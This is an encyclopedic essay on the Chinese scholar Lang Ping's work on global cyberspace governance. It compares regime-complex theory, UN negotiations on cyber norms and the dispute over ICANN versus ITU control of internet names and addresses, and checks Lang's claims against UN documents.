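# Lang Ping on global cyberspace governance and its overlapping regimes

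## Lang Ping and the idea of a regime complex

Lang Ping (郎平) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who writes about how governments, companies and technical bodies make rules for the internet. Lang, who is not the volleyball coach of the same name, has worked at the Institute of World Economics and Politics, part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. In 2014 Lang was deputy head of the institute's office of international political theory. The speakers' biographies in the academy's conference booklet, *Global Governance in a Globalized World* (2021), list Lang as a senior fellow and head of the institute's national security division, and as a visiting scholar at Georgetown University in Washington from February 2013 to January 2014. In July 2022, when Lang was still head of that division, *Experts warn of mounting cyber security risks at forum* (Zhao, 2022) reported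 Lang's view that the war in Ukraine had made cyberspace more unstable, and call for negotiation under the United Nations.

The booklet describes Lang's field as global cyber governance seen from international relations. The articles it lists include a comparison of the international institutions for cyberspace and a study of how companies and civil society take part in governing the internet. Much of this work starts from the fact that no single organisation makes the internet's rules. Lang's 2014 article on bargaining over those rules describes scattered, competing forums but does not use the term "regime complex" (机制复合体), which comes from American research on international institutions. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US defence official, applied the term to cyberspace in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014), and Chinese scholars have since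 drawn on Nye's version.

### The bodies and the two models

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain names and numeric addresses that computers use to find one another on the internet. It is a non-profit corporation under US law, and governments can take part in its procedures but cannot vote. Its remit covers only names and addresses, not espionage or the laws of war.

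The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, and its members are states. Governments use it to negotiate the international framework within which each country allocates its own radio spectrum. They disagree about whether the ITU should also help govern the internet.

The UN General Assembly handles security between states. Its First Committee, which includes every member state, deals with disarmament and international security and drafts resolutions for the full Assembly to vote on. Some of these resolutions set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which experts from a small number of states study security in the use of information technology and try to agree on a report. Early groups often failed to agree. The group that finished in July 2013 concluded that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace. GGE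 reports carry political weight but, unlike treaties, do not bind states.

In the multistakeholder model (多利益攸关方), governments govern together with companies, engineers and civil society. ICANN is the usual example. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a body of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards, goes further and avoids votes. In the multilateral model (多边), states agree among themselves, usually through the United Nations, as in the ITU and the First Committee. Lang's 2022 call for negotiation under the United Nations leans towards the multilateral model, though one sentence in a newspaper does not show what role Lang would give companies and engineers.

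### From regime to regime complex

Political scientists use "regime" to mean a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states and others follow on one issue. Until the early 2000s, most of them studied regimes one at a time, typically a single treaty backed by a single organisation, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor objected that governments seldom make rules on a subject that no institution already covers. Where many institutions already cover a subject, they wrote, one should study "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area", which they called a regime complex.

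Their case was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes. For most of history these were free for anyone to take. By the 1990s governments treated the genes of wild plants as sovereign property, and a growing number let breeders and drug firms patent what they made from those genes. The rules developed through five agreements and organizations rather than a single negotiation: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity. Each had different participants and timetables, and rules agreed in one did not override rules agreed in another.

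Raustiala and Victor conjectured that existing rules in a regime complex limit the choice of new ones. They also expected governments to engage in forum shopping, taking issues to whichever institution is most likely to favour them. Contradictions would be concentrated where institutions meet, and negotiators would cope by writing broad language and leaving the details to be settled in practice. Raustiala and Victor illustrated these conjectures with a single case, which they considered unusually intricate.

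Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, applied the idea to climate policy and defined a regime complex as a "loosely-coupled set of specific regimes". This definition emphasizes how the regimes connect, whereas the 2004 definition emphasized that none of them outranks the others. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, a review of some 15 years of research, returned to the question of rank. They consider the decisive feature to be the lack of an agreed way to settle which rule prevails when two institutions conflict. Nye uses Keohane and Victor's looser definition, which suits cyberspace because one part of the field has a fairly clear hierarchy of its own.

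### Nye's map of cyberspace

Nye wrote the 2014 paper for the Global Commission on Internet Governance, a project of two think tanks. He was responding to commentators who began to warn of a new Cold War over the internet after Western governments lost a vote by 89 to 55 at an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012. Nye thought many of these fears were overstated because they came from treating the dispute between the ITU and ICANN as the whole subject.

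The paper maps the institutions that have some part in governing cyberspace, though the map is deliberately incomplete. It includes ICANN, the engineers' standards bodies, the GGE, the World Trade Organization, Interpol, the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime and the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. Many of these deal mainly with other issues. For instance, a trade agreement may end up settling a privacy dispute, although nobody set up the trade regime with the internet in mind.

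Nye then places cyberspace governance between two extremes, a single integrated institution that imposes rules from the top and scattered practices with no identifiable core and no links between them. Cyberspace has a core, the regime for domain names and technical standards, which holds together because nearly everyone gains from being connected and because the early American standards were already in place when other countries joined. By 2014 no state had found that it would benefit from leaving. Outside that core, interests diverge too far for one set of rules. Nye takes this explanation from Keohane and Victor, who trace the shape of institutions to how interests are distributed, what states gain by linking issues, and how they manage uncertainty.

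To compare the parts, Nye scores seven issues on four dimensions. Domain names and espionage come out almost as opposites.

| Dimension | What it measures | Domain names and standards | Espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Whether the rules form one coherent, mutually supporting set | High | Low |
| Breadth | How many states and other actors have accepted the rules | High | Low |
| Fabric | The mix of state and non-state actors: "tight" where states control the issue, "loose" where others lead | Loose | Mixed |
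| Compliance | How widely actors follow the rules in practice | High | Low |

The domain name scores are more surprising. Private actors dominate this issue, yet its rules are the most coherent and best observed of the seven, so order in cyberspace does not depend on states being in charge.

Norms are hard to establish where states lack a shared interest, as with espionage, which international law does not forbid. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union kept spying within rough limits by expelling each other's diplomats, but spying through networks is so cheap and safe that no similar practice has developed. Washington tried to establish a norm against stealing commercial secrets, as distinct from other spying, but the effort foundered in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

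These scores are Nye's own judgements, and the paper gives no rule for assigning them. The table and the text differ slightly in five of the seven rows. For example, the fabric of espionage is "mixed" in the table but loose in the text, and compliance for war is low in the table but mixed in the text. The gap between domain names and espionage is large enough that these discrepancies don't affect it, but finer rankings, such as privacy against human rights, are not very reliable.

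Nye also uses the map to give advice. A treaty confined to domain names and standards might make sense, but one for cyberspace as a whole could do harm, because it would tie together issues that states can now handle separately. For example, China and the United States can do business online while disagreeing about censorship, and countries can cooperate against cybercrime while differing over espionage.

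Nye also weighs three theories of why regimes last. Realists hold that the most powerful state creates and sustains them, so declining American control of the internet would lead to more fragmentation. Liberal institutionalists explain regimes by the benefits states get from cooperating, and constructivists by how states come to understand their own interests. Nye gives more credit to the last two theories, arguing that the trade and nuclear non-proliferation regimes both adapted after American dominance in those fields faded. His firmest forecast is that no single overarching regime for cyberspace will appear "any time soon".

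### Whether overlap helps or harms cooperation

Nye's advice assumes that loose arrangements do some good, and scholars of regime complexes are divided on this. Defenders argue that overlapping institutions are flexible. A few willing states can try out a norm and later offer it to others, without waiting for a worldwide vote. Specialised bodies bring their own expertise, and private groups excluded from a large intergovernmental organisation may be able to take part elsewhere. It can also be easier to add an institution than to reform one. For example, states created the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria alongside the World Health Organization, as an alternative that was more flexible and more open to the private sector.

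Critics say the same features let governments escape obligations. A government that fails to get its way in one forum can move to another, then cite the new forum's rules as a reason to ignore the old one's. Alter and Raustiala add that following many institutions at once takes lawyers and delegations that poorer states cannot afford, and that when a problem goes unsolved, each organisation can blame the next. They found no agreement among researchers on who gains. Some conclude that complexity returns the advantage to powerful states, while others find that experts, international officials and campaign groups learn to use the gaps.

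Part of the disagreement comes from what a regime complex is compared with. It looks wasteful and evasive beside an ideal institution with one clear set of rules. Keohane and Victor instead compare it with any comprehensive climate regime that governments might actually accept, and they prefer the complex. They do not value loose coupling for its own sake. They require such an arrangement to meet standards that include coherence, effectiveness and accountability, and in 2011 they saw little reason to expect the climate complex to cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

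*Governing cyberspace* (Hofmann and Pawlak, 2023) has since provided some evidence from cyberspace itself, tracing how governments carried rival definitions of it from one organisation to another. A government would link cyberspace to an issue its partners already cared about, such as development or crime, or cut a link that someone else had made, and look for a forum where its definition could win. Regional and like-minded groups were the easiest places to start. The mismatched rules eventually became a burden, especially for countries of the Global South, which backed a Russian call to negotiate in the United Nations.

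Overlap did encourage forum shopping, as the critics had warned, but bringing the debate into one organisation did not produce agreement. Hofmann and Pawlak find that this hardened a division between governments that stress accountability and those that stress sovereignty, and left room only for piecemeal steps. They rely mainly on documents from a First Committee working group open to all UN members and on their own attendance at UN talks, so their findings apply more to security between states than to domain names.

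### Two meanings of fragmentation

People who write about the internet use "fragmentation" to mean two things. Institutional fragmentation is the division of authority over one issue among many bodies with different members and rules. When a phone opens a web page, it uses radio spectrum that a government has allocated within the ITU's framework and a domain name that ICANN coordinates. The page loads even though neither organisation answers to the other.

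Internet fragmentation, or "Balkanisation", is the splitting of the network itself, or of its use, along national or technical lines. Dominioni's *互联网碎片化与网络安全* ("Internet Fragmentation and Cybersecurity"), a 2023 primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of a rival domain name system. Two people could then type the same address and reach different sites, because names would no longer be matched to numeric addresses in the same way worldwide. Dominioni considers this among the worst forms of fragmentation, but judges that the internet's foundations remain stable and largely open.

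Cyberspace can thus be institutionally fragmented but technically whole, which is roughly how Nye saw it in 2014. The danger would come if authority over the core were divided, with two organisations running separate systems of names. Not everyone separates the two ideas. Dominioni notes that a policy network of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum, counts fragmented governance as one dimension of internet fragmentation, alongside the technical layer and the user's experience.

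Institutional fragmentation also differs slightly in meaning from a regime complex. *Is Global Governance Fragmented, Polycentric, or Complex?* (2019), a review of research that maps institutions as networks, treats fragmentation, polycentricity (the existence of many centres of decision) and complexity as separate but overlapping strands of work. In Nye's scheme, the difference is a matter of degree, and a regime complex lies about halfway to complete fragmentation because its parts keep some connection with one another.

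## Lang's 2014 account of bargaining over cyberspace rules

Lang's article "全球网络空间规则制定的合作与博弈" ("Cooperation and Bargaining in Making Rules for Global Cyberspace") appeared in 2014 in the Chinese journal *国际展望*. It is mostly about security, and covers which online threats governments will fight together, which they will argue over, and what kind of rules they are likely to accept. Lang wrote it partly as advice to the Chinese government.

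### Four threats

Lang divides cyberspace threats into organised crime, terrorism, ordinary cyber conflict and cyberwar. In Lang's account, governments mostly cooperate against crime and terrorism and compete over conflict and war. Nearly every government loses when a gang empties bank accounts or a terrorist group recruits online, so governments have a reason to help one another. In a conflict between states, governments target each other, and each would like to limit its rivals' weapons while keeping its own.

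UN talks had split in much the same way. In *Cyber norm emergence at the United Nations*, a Harvard discussion paper that Lang cites, Maurer (2011) separates a "politico-military" stream about cyberwar from an "economic" stream about cybercrime. Diplomats handled cyberwar in the First Committee and cybercrime mainly in the Third, which deals with social and humanitarian questions.

In practice the four threats are hard to distinguish. Huang Zhixiong (2016), in *国际法在网络空间的适用* ("The Application of International Law in Cyberspace"), points out that one government may treat a hacking attack as a crime, while another treats the same attack as terrorism and a third as an armed attack under the UN Charter. The label matters because an armed attack gives the victim a right of self-defence.

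Governments also disagree about what counts as terrorism. China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (2011). States that accepted it would cooperate against information that incites terrorism and information that undermines another country's "spiritual and cultural environment". In a press report that Maurer quotes, American officials described Russia's call for a ban on "cyberterrorism" as an attempt to restrict political speech.

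States disagreed even about crime. Russia rejected part of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, arguing that it would let foreign police conduct online searches inside Russia. Lang's division between cooperation and competition is therefore more useful as a rough ranking of how hard agreement will be than as a strict boundary.

### The norm life cycle

Lang borrows the norm life cycle from the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink to explain how rules emerge. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. During the first stage, emergence, promoters try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the norm. If they succeed, the norm passes a tipping point and spreads quickly, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. Finally, states internalise the norm and take it for granted.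 Many norms never complete the cycle.

Promoters also need somewhere to persuade others, which Finnemore and Sikkink call an organisational platform. In Lang's version, governments are the promoters and international organisations are the platforms. Maurer, who applied the same theory to the UN's cyber talks three years earlier, gives international officials a larger part than Lang's simpler version does. The ITU's secretary-general campaigned for "cyber peace" as an alternative to talk of cyberwar, so Maurer treats the ITU as both a platform and a promoter.

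Lang places cyberspace at the first stage, as Maurer did. In the theory's terms, promoters were still trying to persuade others, and no norm yet had the support of enough states to start a cascade.

### Three phases at the United Nations

Lang describes bargaining at three levels: technical matters, military security and responses to particular disputes. At the technical level, governments argue over who should run the domain name system. Lang divides the United Nations talks on military security into phases that start in 1998, 2005 and 2010. Maurer's phases are the same except that the last begins in 2009.

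In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister asked the UN secretary-general to circulate a draft resolution on information technology and international security. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution invited states to give their views on definitions and on developing "international principles", a possible first step towards an arms control treaty. The United States and European governments suspected that such a treaty could serve as cover for limiting the free flow of information. Russia reintroduced the resolution every year, and it had no co-sponsors until 2005.

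The second phase began in October 2005, when the First Committee took a recorded vote on the resolution for the first time. The United States cast the only vote against it. The resolution passed anyway, and Washington kept opposing it until 2008. The first GGE also failed in 2005. A member of the Russian delegation, quoted by Maurer, said the main obstacle was whether existing international law, including the laws of war, was sufficient to deal with hostile uses of the technology. China and seven other states joined Russia as sponsors in 2006, and more followed.

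From 2009 the committee again adopted the resolution without a vote. In 2010 the United States co-sponsored it for the first time, and the number of sponsors grew to about three dozen. That year the second GGE agreed on a report, which recommended further talks on norms, measures to build confidence between states, and help for less developed countries. The third GGE issued its report in 2013.

On Lang's theory, the growth from one sponsor to about three dozen looks like a norm gathering support, but the United States signed up to a weaker text than Russia had originally proposed. By 2010, the request for definitions was gone, and milder references to "international concepts" and "possible measures" had replaced "international principles".

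The timing of the American change also suggests that persuasion at the United Nations only partly explains it. The 2005 vote came when relations between the Bush administration and the United Nations were at a historic low, and the reversal came after Barack Obama took office and attempted a "reset" with Russia. Maurer admits that the norm life cycle does not explain these shifts, and the same limit applies to Lang's use of it.

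### Two statements checked against UN documents

Lang writes that the 2013 GGE report reached no clear view on existing international law, but this is wrong on the central point of whether that law applies. Paragraph 19 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) reads "International law, and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable", and calls that law essential to peace and stability. The next paragraph applies state sovereignty to what states do online and to the network infrastructure on their territory. The next GGE's 2015 report repeated that the 2013 group had found international law applicable.

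The experts left open how the law applies. Paragraph 16 calls for further study of this and allows for new norms over time, and Lang's wording is close to that paragraph. Translation may also have influenced Lang's account. Huang translates paragraph 19 into Chinese as saying that the "application" of international law is essential, which is less direct than the English. Huang still reads the report as an international consensus that the law applies.

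The mistake affects Lang's argument because it makes the talks look less advanced than they were. By 2013 experts from 15 states, including China, Russia and the United States, had accepted one general principle. They now disagreed about what it required in particular cases, such as when a cyberattack justifies the use of force.

Lang also dates the submission of the code of conduct to 2012, but the four governments sent their letter on 12 September 2011, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms in *China, Russia and Other Countries Submit the Document of International Code* (2011). The error is harmless because both dates fall in Lang's third phase. The 2013 experts only "noted" the code, and in January 2015 its sponsors, who by then numbered six, submitted a revised version.

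### The indictment of five Chinese officers

Lang illustrates the third level of bargaining, responses to particular disputes, with a recent case. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers for stealing commercial secrets through computer networks. Zhu Qichao (2014), in *中美网络安全战略博弈* ("The Strategic Contest between China and the United States over Cybersecurity"), describes the charges as part of a year of mutual accusation that began with Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Lang considers settling such a dispute through bilateral talks or a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

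A WTO case would have been risky because it was unclear whether existing law distinguishes stealing commercial secrets from other spying, as Washington does. Huang argues that American officials and think tanks misread the WTO's agreement on intellectual property to support this distinction. Huang is a Chinese international lawyer and a sharp critic of American policy, so this reading should not be taken as neutral.

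Huang also sees the indictment as an attempt to make a rule. By prosecuting, Washington set a precedent that might influence other states' behavior and eventually become customary international law, or be written into a regional trade agreement. This would require neither Beijing's consent nor a WTO ruling, so it adds a third possibility to Lang's two.

The first result came from bilateral talks in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The pledge was political and had no means of enforcement. It was the kind of informal rule Lang expected, though it covered only two states.

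### The forecast and the later expert groups

Lang expected no global agreement on cyberspace soon and thought informal rules would come first. Maurer summarises legal scholars' general explanation for why this might happen. While a subject is still changing, states often prefer "soft law", meaning non-binding written commitments. As they get used to these commitments, they sometimes turn them into treaties.

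The GGEs provide the most direct test. *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior* (2019), a compilation by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out the earlier groups' results side by side. The table adds the later groups.

| Group | Result | What it agreed on international law |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | No consensus | Nothing |
| 2009–2010 | Consensus report | Existing agreements contain relevant norms, and states could develop more |
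| 2012–2013 | Consensus report | International law, including the UN Charter, is applicable |
| 2014–2015 | Consensus report | Noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, "where applicable" |
| 2016–2017 | No consensus | Nothing |
| 2019–2021 | Consensus report | International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict |

The 2015 report fits Lang's forecast well. In it, the group commented on international law and agreed on a list of explicitly voluntary norms for responsible state behaviour. The failure two years later showed how quickly agreement could stop once experts tried to say more about how the law applied. Lang's forecast allowed for slow progress, but not for such a reversal.

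After that failure, the General Assembly set up a sixth GGE and a separate working group open to every member state. The two ran concurrently between 2018 and 2021, each under its own resolution, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026). In its July 2021 report, the sixth GGE tied humanitarian law to armed conflict, which went a little further than the 2015 list of principles but still left open much of the question of how the law applies.

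### A permanent forum without a treaty

A second open working group began in 2021. Its mandate, repeated in the United Nations' *2021-2025 年信息和通信技术安全和使用安全不限成员名额工作组的最后报告* (2025), allowed it to change existing norms or add new ones, but only by consensus. It adopted a final report on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026) explains in *Global Cyber Security* that the main result was that states agreed for the first time to create a permanent UN mechanism for security in the use of information technology.

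The Global Mechanism held its organisational session in March 2026 and elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair. States at the session could not agree on a provisional agenda or on who should help run the two thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*.

States adopted the agenda without objection at the first substantive meeting, on 20–24 July. López had chosen Australia and Egypt to lead the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the one on building countries' capacity to protect it. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the July meeting, reports that Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who wanted all member states to make these appointments. States also disagreed about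 objections that had kept some outside organisations from being accredited. In November the chair was still circulating guiding questions for the thematic groups.

None of this amounts to the global agreement that Lang thought unlikely. Several delegations reaffirmed in March that international law applies to cyberspace, so the principle that Lang missed in the 2013 report now has support well beyond a small group of experts. Russia still wants a treaty. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAMIB, describes the Russian delegation pressing for legally binding agreements in July. Other delegations put more weight on carrying out existing voluntary commitments.

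Lang was right that informal rules would come first, but twelve years later they have not led to a binding agreement on security between states. The forecast was also fairly safe because it gave no date, and Nye reached a similar conclusion the same year by mapping interests and institutions, without relying on the norm life cycle. The forecast's success is therefore weak evidence for that theory.

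### The cybercrime convention

The binding global agreement that emerged concerns crime, where Lang thought cooperation was easier. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reported that 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Zagaris (2025), in *Seventy Countries Sign the UN Cybercrime Convention*, reported that China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first signatories. Governments on both sides of the security dispute were willing to sign the treaty, which is the best evidence for Lang's division of threats.

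Signing does not bind a state to the convention, which takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. VOV World's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification of cybercrime convention with UN* reports that Vietnam ratified it in April 2026, one of the first three countries to do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that more states, including India and Norway, were still signing that September.

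States that wanted to cooperate against cybercriminals still competed over whose rules should govern that cooperation. In 2016, as Huang described, Western governments wanted to make the Budapest Convention the worldwide standard, while China and Russia wanted a new treaty under the United Nations. The Budapest Convention remains in use and had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

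## ICANN, the ITU and the dispute over who should govern the internet

In Lang's 2014 article, bargaining at the technical level concerns the internet's names and addresses. The United States government had final authority over them for most of the internet's history. Lang follows the dispute over that authority from 1998, when an engineer briefly moved part of the system without US permission, to 2014, when the US government offered to give up its role.

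### American control of the root

When someone types a web address ending in .cn, their computer has to find the machines that hold the records for .cn. It can find them through the root servers, which all copy one master list, the root zone file. Whoever controls that file decides which endings, or top-level domains, exist and who runs them.

In the late 1990s an American company, Network Solutions, kept the file under an agreement with the US government. Jon Postel, an engineer at the University of Southern California, managed the assignment of names and numbers, and the people who ran the servers trusted him. On 28 January 1998 Postel asked eight of the twelve operators who copied the company's file to copy it from his machine instead, and they did. Users noticed nothing because the two files were identical. After a White House adviser objected, Postel reversed the change within days and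 described it as a test.

American control turned out to depend on the operators' willingness to keep copying the official list. The US Commerce Department was already planning to hand the system to a private body, and ICANN began work in California later that year. But the department kept a contract with ICANN, and every change to the root zone file needed the department's approval. In *Rising China and Internet Governance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Nanni (2022) identifies this special role as one of the main points of contention until the contract ended in 2016.

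### Lang's two conflicts

Lang sees two conflicts here. The United States and Europe disagreed about control, while both opposed China and Russia over the model of governance.

European governments broadly accepted that companies and engineers should run the domain name system, but objected to one government supervising it. In 2005 the European Union proposed replacing American oversight with an international arrangement, and the United States refused. The European Commission raised the matter again in February 2014, after Snowden's disclosures had damaged trust in the country. China and Russia wanted a larger change, from the multistakeholder model to the multilateral one.

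The 2005 proposal came during preparations for the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments compromised in the Tunis Agenda. One clause reads "Policy authority for Internet-related public policy issues is the sovereign right of States". Others left day-to-day technical work to the bodies already doing it and set up the Internet Governance Forum, which was open to anyone who wanted to discuss policy but had no power to make binding decisions. The compromise did not specify where technical work ends and public policy begins. Adding a new top-level domain, for example, takes a small edit to a file, but governments may care a great deal about the name.

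### What happened in Dubai

In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone operators in different countries connect their networks and pay one another. Russia, China and several Arab governments circulated a draft that would have given states equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, then withdrew it during the conference.

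The final text was milder. It included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and a separate, non-binding resolution called for all governments to have an equal role in international internet governance. American negotiators argued that the internet did not belong in the treaty and that governments could use the article on bulk messages to justify controlling content.

Of the ITU's 193 members at the time, about 150 sent delegations, and 144 of these had the right to sign. On the last day, 89 signed and 55 did not. These figures count signatures, though Nye presents them as a vote. In a separate formal vote, delegates approved, by 77 to 33, a sentence about states' right of access to international telecommunication services.

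The signatures only partly match Lang's second conflict. The United States, Canada, Japan and every member of the European Union declined to sign, while China and Russia signed. But Brazil, Mexico and South Korea also signed, and India and Kenya did not. Some of the 55 delegations that did not sign wanted to consult their capitals first. The treaty also dealt with mobile roaming and came with a resolution on connections for landlocked countries. A government could therefore sign it without wanting the ITU to replace ICANN, so the 89 signatories cannot all be counted as supporters of the multilateral model.

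The revised treaty took effect in 2015 for the governments that had accepted it. The others stayed with the 1988 version, so two sets of rules applied even though governments had negotiated in a single organisation.

### The American offer and São Paulo

On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it intended to give up its role in the domain name system. It asked ICANN to organise a plan for the transfer and said it would reject any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in its place. The offer addressed the main European complaint but ruled out what China and Russia wanted.

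The following month Brazil hosted NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo that grew out of President Dilma Rousseff's anger at American surveillance. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners took turns to speak at separate microphones. They produced a non-binding statement of principles that condemned mass surveillance in cautious terms and backed the multistakeholder model. Russia and Cuba would not support the statement, and India had reservations.

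Brazil had signed in Dubai sixteen months earlier. Its government evidently saw no contradiction between giving states a larger role in telecommunications and letting others help govern the internet. That position does not fit easily into either of Lang's camps.

### The case for each model

Supporters of the multistakeholder model point out that private companies and universities own most of the internet's networks, and that the operators of these networks choose which technical standards to use. A government can vote for a standard, but the standard is useless until operators adopt it. Engineers sum up their alternative to voting as "rough consensus and running code", meaning that a proposal advances once its authors have dealt with the serious objections and someone has shown that it works.

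These supporters can also argue that governments are slower, since they took 24 years to revise the 1988 telecommunications treaty and then split over the result. And they fear that if governments managed the core together, those that censor at home would gain influence over what people elsewhere can publish or read.

The case for multilateral governance begins with equality between states. In *中方关于网络主权的立场* ("China's Position on Cyber Sovereignty"), a paper for a UN working group on information security, the Chinese government derives several rights from the UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality. A state may choose its own way of governing the internet without outside interference, regulate networks and data on its territory, defend itself, and take an equal part in making international rules.

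By that standard the American contract was unfair, because one government approved changes to every country's domain while the rest could only advise. Xu (2021), in *A Chinese Perspective on the Future of Cyberspace*, mentions that many non-Western countries worry that their national domains might in theory be removed. Supporters add that a meeting open to everyone still favours those who can afford to send staff, often large Western companies. Nanni notes that scholars also disagree about how far the openness of multistakeholder bodies hides the power of some participants.

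The engineers' argument is most convincing for protocols, where people soon notice a bad rule because something stops working. It is weaker for crime or privacy, because technical skill does not give anyone the authority to decide how much surveillance a society should accept. The argument from equality between states was strongest while the US government held the contract. It is less convincing for people whose own government censors them, because giving that government an equal vote does not give them a say.

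### Where Lang stands

Lang thinks states are bound to intervene, but that companies, engineers and civil society still have a role. Lang also wants governments to balance sovereignty against connectivity. The article was written in 2014, before the United States gave up its contract with ICANN.

A government that filters all traffic at its borders gains control over what its citizens see, but makes trade and research with other countries harder. If it set up its own domain name root, its citizens could lose reliable access to foreign sites. Lang's position therefore allows strong national regulation and gives governments a reason to keep the common system of names. It does not settle who should decide when national regulation and the common system conflict.

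Lang later contributed to *网络主权:理论与实践(3.0版)* ("Cyber Sovereignty: Theory and Practice, Version 3.0", 2021), a collective work on sovereignty, as one of ten experts in a group convened by Huang Zhixiong. Version 3.0 presents states as the key actors in keeping order in cyberspace and acknowledges that they disagree about how to exercise sovereignty there. Several of its sentences appear word for word in the Chinese government's position paper. The 2019 version, from Wuhan University and two research institutes, rejects the idea that cyber sovereignty means closing cyberspace or splitting it up. That is compatible with Lang's concern for connectivity, but a text with so many contributors cannot establish Lang's own views.

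The position paper also shows why sovereignty alone cannot settle every case. China claims jurisdiction over certain online conduct abroad that has a genuine and sufficient connection to China. Another state could claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, and both could cite sovereignty. For such conflicts, the paper recommends that states use these powers with restraint and reciprocity, and seek one another's help.

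### After the American contract

The Commerce Department's contract expired on 30 September 2016, after a federal judge refused a request from four US states to block the transfer. The department no longer approves changes to the root zone file. A new ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, carries out the technical work, and groups within ICANN gained the power to reject its budget or remove its board. Governments, acting jointly through their advisory committee, are one of the five groups that share this power. If they agree on advice without any formal objection, the board can reject it only with a 60 per cent vote.

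This removed the main cause of the conflict Lang saw between the United States and Europe, but it did not persuade everyone that the new arrangement would work. In May 2017, Chu Nan of the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, said that the community's new powers were untested, that much of the work on accountability remained, and that it was unclear how Chinese participants could take part effectively. The remarks are summarised in *上海论坛2017观点集萃* ("Selected Views from Shanghai Forum 2017"). Chu's last point assumes that Chinese participants would take part in the new arrangement, rather than calling for the ITU to take over.

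The fear about national domains was tested in 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru and Russia's other national domains after Russia's full-scale invasion. ICANN refused within days, saying that its role was to keep the internet working and that it had no power to impose sanctions. It could decide differently in a future case, but here it protected the domains of a government that had long opposed its model, at a time when many Western governments were imposing sanctions on Russia.

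ICANN was still subject to the law after it became independent of the Commerce Department, and Lang's expectation that states would step in is more accurate here. ICANN had long required companies that sell domain names to publish their customers' contact details. When the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, ICANN had to let the companies hide much of this information. European legislators had therefore changed a worldwide practice without a treaty or a seat on ICANN's board.

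Nanni's thesis examines how Chinese companies, officials and engineers behaved in ICANN, the Internet Engineering Task Force and 3GPP, a body that writes mobile network standards. It combines an analysis of who exchanged messages on mailing lists with documents and interviews with 29 people. Nanni found that Chinese participants increasingly adapted to multistakeholder governance as they gained influence within it, and that Beijing does not fully control China's private companies. The government has increased its control over online activity through domestic rules and technical measures instead of building a separate internet, because Chinese participants want to keep the benefits of a global connection. Xu puts the digital economy at 38.6 per cent of China's GDP in 2020, which gives a sense of what is at stake.

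This is close to the balance Lang recommended, at least for China. But Nanni's evidence comes mostly from technical bodies, and a company can cooperate with engineers on a standard without endorsing their model for public policy. Huawei and its partners also turned to the ITU, where from 2019 they promoted New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocol. Western governments and engineers objected that this work belonged with the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the proposal failed to win enough support.

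### The summit review of 2025

Governments could have reopened the compromise at the twentieth anniversary of the Tunis summit, but they kept it. The UN General Assembly adopted the outcome document of the twenty-year review by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The document makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports. Before that, governments had to renew the forum's mandate for it to continue.

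Supporters of the multistakeholder model were pleased with the outcome, and a coalition of technical organisations called it a positive signal, according to CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance*. Their gain was limited because the forum still cannot make rules, and governments negotiated the final text among themselves after consulting other stakeholders.

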